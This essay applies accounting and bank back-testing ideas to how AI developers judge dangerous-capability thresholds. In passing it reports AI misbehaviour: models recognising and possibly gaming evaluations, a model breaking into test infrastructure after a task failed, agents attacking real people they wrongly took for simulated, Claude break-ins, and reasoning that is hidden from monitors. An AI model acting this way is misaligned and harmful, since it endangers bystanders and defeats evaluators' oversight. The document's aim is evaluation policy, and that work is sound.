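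Accounting uses money as a common unit. Enron could set a gain on gas contracts against a loss on technology shares because both were in dollars, and its auditor could ask whether an error was large compared with the year's profit. OpenAI measures biological ability partly by R² and cyber ability partly by how far a model gets with an attack, while Anthropic's research threshold is a multiple of an earlier rate of progress. These measures share no unit, so nobody can add them up or say which of two errors is larger.

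Fair value also has one definition for every firm, whereas AI developers have no agreed method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer can compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe enough. It can test for one skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as laboratory technique. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and others not. The Forum adds that other methods may be equally valid if they rigorously link the evidence to the conclusion.

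Rating a new model by comparing it with an older one resembles valuing a bond from the yields on similar bonds, except that the older model's rating comes from the developer's own earlier judgement rather than from actual trades. If that judgement was wrong, the error carries over to the new model's rating.

Unlike revaluing a contract, testing a model can harm people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

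### A model may notice the test

Unlike an asset being valued by an accountant, a model might change its behaviour when it is evaluated. In 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published on December 2.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's audit, which used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The share for three other recent Claude models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how this awareness changed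 the model's behaviour, or by how much.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. One that deliberately does badly will look less capable than it is, while one that cheats can look more capable. In one case AISI describes, a configuration error had made a cyber task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the test's own infrastructure.

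A model's awareness of being tested has already weakened the evidence from one outside evaluation. Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model so often remarked that it was being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's tests because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

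Evaluators should not ignore bad behaviour just because the model suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident that led AISI to pause its tests. The paper reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

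Evaluators often look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

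### How banks back-test their risk models

Banks can test their models of trading risk because every trading day produces a new result. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how supervisors should interpret these tests. At the 99% level, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions (losses above the reported value at risk) in 250 trading days. Since an accurate model can produce more through bad luck, the Committee defined three zones for the number of exceptions.

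| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model with twice as many exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 1 in 4,000 | 3% |

The multipliers come from the current rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). They scale the capital a bank needs for the risk its model measures, so ten exceptions raise the requirement by a third. The chances come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of exceptions if every day is an independent trial.

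A supervisor can mistakenly penalise an accurate model or pass an inaccurate one. Even with 250 results, a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Amber results are ambiguous, so the Saudi central bank's rulebook encourages a bank to supply more information about its model before the supervisor acts (SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*).

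One contributor to a *Panel Discussion* on the 1996 rules pointed out that the rules treat a year's trading as 250 independent experiments. Large losses tend to cluster in a crisis, so the true number of independent results is smaller. The same contributor complained that the consequences of failing were vague and left largely to the regulator.

### How many judgements a developer would need

The same arithmetic works for threshold judgements, provided someone later learns which ones were right. Suppose a developer claims that when it finds a model to be below a threshold, it is wrong only 5% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. A supervisor waits for 27 such findings with known outcomes and challenges the developer if four or more were wrong.

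If the developer's claim is true, the chance of exactly k errors is:

C(27, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁷⁻ᵏ

Here C(27, k) is the number of ways to choose k findings out of 27. The probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 add up to 95.6%, so the supervisor would wrongly challenge an accurate developer 4.4% of the time. With an error rate of 20%, they add up to 18%, so the supervisor would challenge the inaccurate developer 82% of the time.

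Fewer outcomes make the test much weaker. If the supervisor had ten findings and challenged any developer with three or more errors, it would wrongly challenge an accurate developer 1.2% of the time but catch the inaccurate one only 32% of the time.

A developer that releases six major models a year and judges each against three thresholds makes 18 judgements a year. If it judges every model to be below every threshold, and only one in five of those judgements is ever shown to be right or wrong, the supervisor has to wait seven and a half years for 27 outcomes. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold twice in 2026, so the early outcomes would probably concern definitions the company no longer used.

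The findings would not be independent either, because the same staff apply similar tests to successive models. Most would also be easy to get right. A developer could build an excellent record on models that were nowhere near a threshold and still misjudge models close to one, just as some banks looked cautious in the calm years before 2007.

Banks have plenty of results because they test forecasts of ordinary trading days instead of waiting for a bank to fail. Developers could similarly publish a forecast before each test, such as a range they are 90% sure will contain the model's score. About nine in ten scores should then fall within their ranges, and a single model could supply dozens of results. After a few models, outsiders would know whether the developer's staff were overconfident and whether they usually underestimated their models. The forecasts would not show whether 0.60 was the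 right threshold for the SHP2 protein test, but developers could start publishing them with the next release.

### Which outcomes could serve

Randomised trials would give the clearest outcomes. A trial that compares people with and without the model can show whether the developer overestimated or underestimated how much the model helps. The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies better evidence of real-world risk than automated tests. Anthropic found long trials too slow to guide a release, but a late result can still show whether the judgement was right.

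However, these trials need about 200 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers might recruit 400 novices, but they are unlikely to find 400 experienced virologists.

Trials of AI's effect on research are also becoming harder because many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time taken on each task less informative (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated research are getting harder to measure in general.

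Incidents are another possible source of evidence. A model that breaks into a real company's computers clearly has the ability to do so. But incidents can only prove that a developer rated a model too low, not too high, and somebody has to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that found three break-ins by Claude missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across those transcripts and found a fourth case, from January, which a supervisor counting incidents in July would have missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

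A developer could also keep its old models and re-test them with better methods, much as an auditor uses later events to check a valuation. It should set the rules for re-testing in advance, because a higher score might come from tools that nobody had at the time of the original finding. A repeated low score is weaker evidence than a higher one, because a still better method might raise it. METR likewise relied on later evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February report.

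Finally, a second team could judge the same model without seeing the developer's answer. This would be much quicker than waiting for an incident, but it would only measure how far the teams disagree, and both could miss the same problem. They may also rely on the same evidence. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, so its agreement with Anthropic is weaker support than a fully separate test would be.

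After some years, a supervisor that combined all four sources could probably detect a developer that was often wrong. But it could not tell whether this month's model is above a threshold, which is what a release decision depends on.

### How finance treats values that nobody can check

Banks also hold assets whose true value may not be known for decades, so financial rules limit what a firm can gain from an estimate before anyone can check it.

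The Basel rules require staff independent of the traders to verify prices and model inputs at least once a month. For assets without a market price, many banks also send their values to a service that collects them from several banks and returns the average. Each bank can then see whether it is an outlier without learning any competitor's figure. Formal independence is not enough, because price checkers can be too few and too tolerant, as JPMorgan's were.

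The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it. Developers could also pool their estimates of the SHP2 score at which they would worry, so that OpenAI could learn whether 0.60 was unusually high.

**Deferral of day-one profit.** In late 2002 an American accounting body, the Emerging Issues Task Force, withdrew the rule requiring firms to mark energy trading contracts to market. The same decision, EITF 02-3, stopped firms from booking a profit on the day they signed a derivative unless market data supported its value. If the 20-year contract worth $98.2 million counted as a derivative, the firm could not have booked a profit at signing, because no market data supported its forecasts.

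The US later removed this ban in its 2006 fair value standard, so an American firm can sometimes book a first-day profit based on its own model. The international standard, IFRS 9, still requires a firm to defer the difference between its valuation and the price it paid if the valuation depends on unobservable inputs. The firm can recognise the profit later only as time passes or when there is a change in another factor that a buyer would take into account.

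A developer could defer the benefits of a favourable judgement in the same way. It might release a model to a small group first and widen access as independent evidence confirmed that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI did something like this when it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers, though it had already rated the model Critical.

The EU's prudent valuation rules require banks to work out a second, more cautious value for assets they hold at fair value. Large banks must be 90% confident that they could sell the asset for at least this value. If a bank records an asset at €100 million but is 90% confident only of getting €93 million, it deducts the €7 million difference from its regulatory capital. The accounts still show investors the best estimate of €100 million, while the supervisor relies on the cautious value.

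The EU's Code of Practice for AI has a looser version of this rule, with no percentage comparable to the banks' 90%. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include safety margins to allow for the limits of their assessments (Apollo Research, 2026).

**A floor under the firm's own model.** In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models, however convincing, may not reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. The bank with $100 billion of home loans counts them at 15% of their value under its own model, instead of the standard 35%. If these loans were its whole business, the floor would be 72.5% of $35 billion, or $25.4 billion, and the bank would need $2.0 billion of capital instead of $1.2 billion.

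AI has no standard formula for setting such a floor, but a crude floor is possible. If a new model scored at least as well on agreed tests as an older model that required strict safeguards, it would still need most of those safeguards, even if its developer judged it less dangerous.

### The 90% rule and Anthropic's research threshold

Prudent valuation is the easiest of these rules to try on a real threshold judgement. A cautious estimate is low for an asset's value but high for a dangerous ability, so a developer could place its model below a threshold only if it was at least 90% confident that the model belonged there.

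METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is 2. The upper end of the interval is further from 1.9 than the lower end, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve, is a reasonable approximation. The calculation has three steps:

1. The interval runs from ln 1.5 = 0.405 to ln 2.8 = 1.030. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is (1.030 − 0.405) ÷ 3.92 = 0.159.
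2. With a median of 1.9, the threshold lies (ln 2 − ln 1.9) ÷ 0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above the middle. The chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2 is therefore about 37%.
3. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, at 1.9 × e^(1.28 × 0.159), or about 2.3.

Anthropic could be only 63% confident of being below 2, so under the 90% rule it would have to treat the threshold as crossed. The 63% is a rough figure because the interval is not centred exactly on 1.9, even on a logarithmic scale. If the median were 2.05, the interval's centre on that scale, the confidence would fall to 44%, and Anthropic would still have to treat the threshold as crossed.

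This is one indicator, and METR measured it after Anthropic's August report, so it does not prove that the August judgement was wrong. It covers only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on many of the benchmarks behind it. It does not show how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which also matters for the threshold.

The rule would also leave the developer some room to choose its answer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If that estimate is about as uncertain as the main one, its 90th percentile is only 1.7, which does not cross the threshold. Someone would therefore need to fix the choice of data before anyone knew the result. Otherwise, a developer could pass by picking the data that kept its estimate below the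 threshold.

### What caution costs

If there is a 37% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, treating it as crossed will be a false alarm 63% of the time. Too much prudence leaves a bank holding some unnecessary capital, but it may lead an AI developer to delay a useful model by weeks, interrupt customers' legitimate work and tie up security staff who could be fixing something else. Defenders also lose access to a tool that finds flaws in their software. A less careful competitor may gain customers in the meantime, which could leave the public worse off.

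Frequent false alarms also tire the people who have to respond to them. If employees have seen their company declare several thresholds crossed without any harm following, they may take the next declaration less seriously, and executives will be tempted to loosen the threshold definitions.

Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed threshold would be than a false alarm. A rule that requires 90% confidence that a threshold has not been crossed makes the developer act whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10%. This makes sense if a miss costs at least nine times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $1 billion, a miss would have to cost at least $9 billion, because a 10% chance of losing $9 billion and a 90% chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected cost of $900 million. If the chance of a crossing is 37%, acting is worthwhile as long as a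 miss costs at least about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm.

Nine-to-one odds are surely too low for abilities that could kill thousands of people. They may be too high for an early warning such as Anthropic's research threshold, since a company can recognise that a few weeks late without disaster. A sensible rule could therefore require more than 90% confidence about new biological weapons and less about the speed of research. The evidence needed can also depend on the response. An outside review costs little, so a 37% chance is enough to justify one, while stopping a release might need stronger evidence.

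The rule effectively lowers the threshold when measurements are poor. With METR's margin of error, Anthropic could report that it was below 2 only if its best estimate was 1.63 or less. To report this with an estimate of 1.9, it would need a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 2.06, about a quarter as wide on the logarithmic scale. That would take about 16 times as much independent data.

This gives a developer a good reason to measure more carefully, since uncertainty now counts against it. But it also gives the developer a reason to report a narrower range than the evidence supports, so an evaluator should set the range, or at least check it. The developer should also publish its best estimate next to the cautious figure, as European banks do, so that readers can tell a model that is probably dangerous from one that nobody has measured well.
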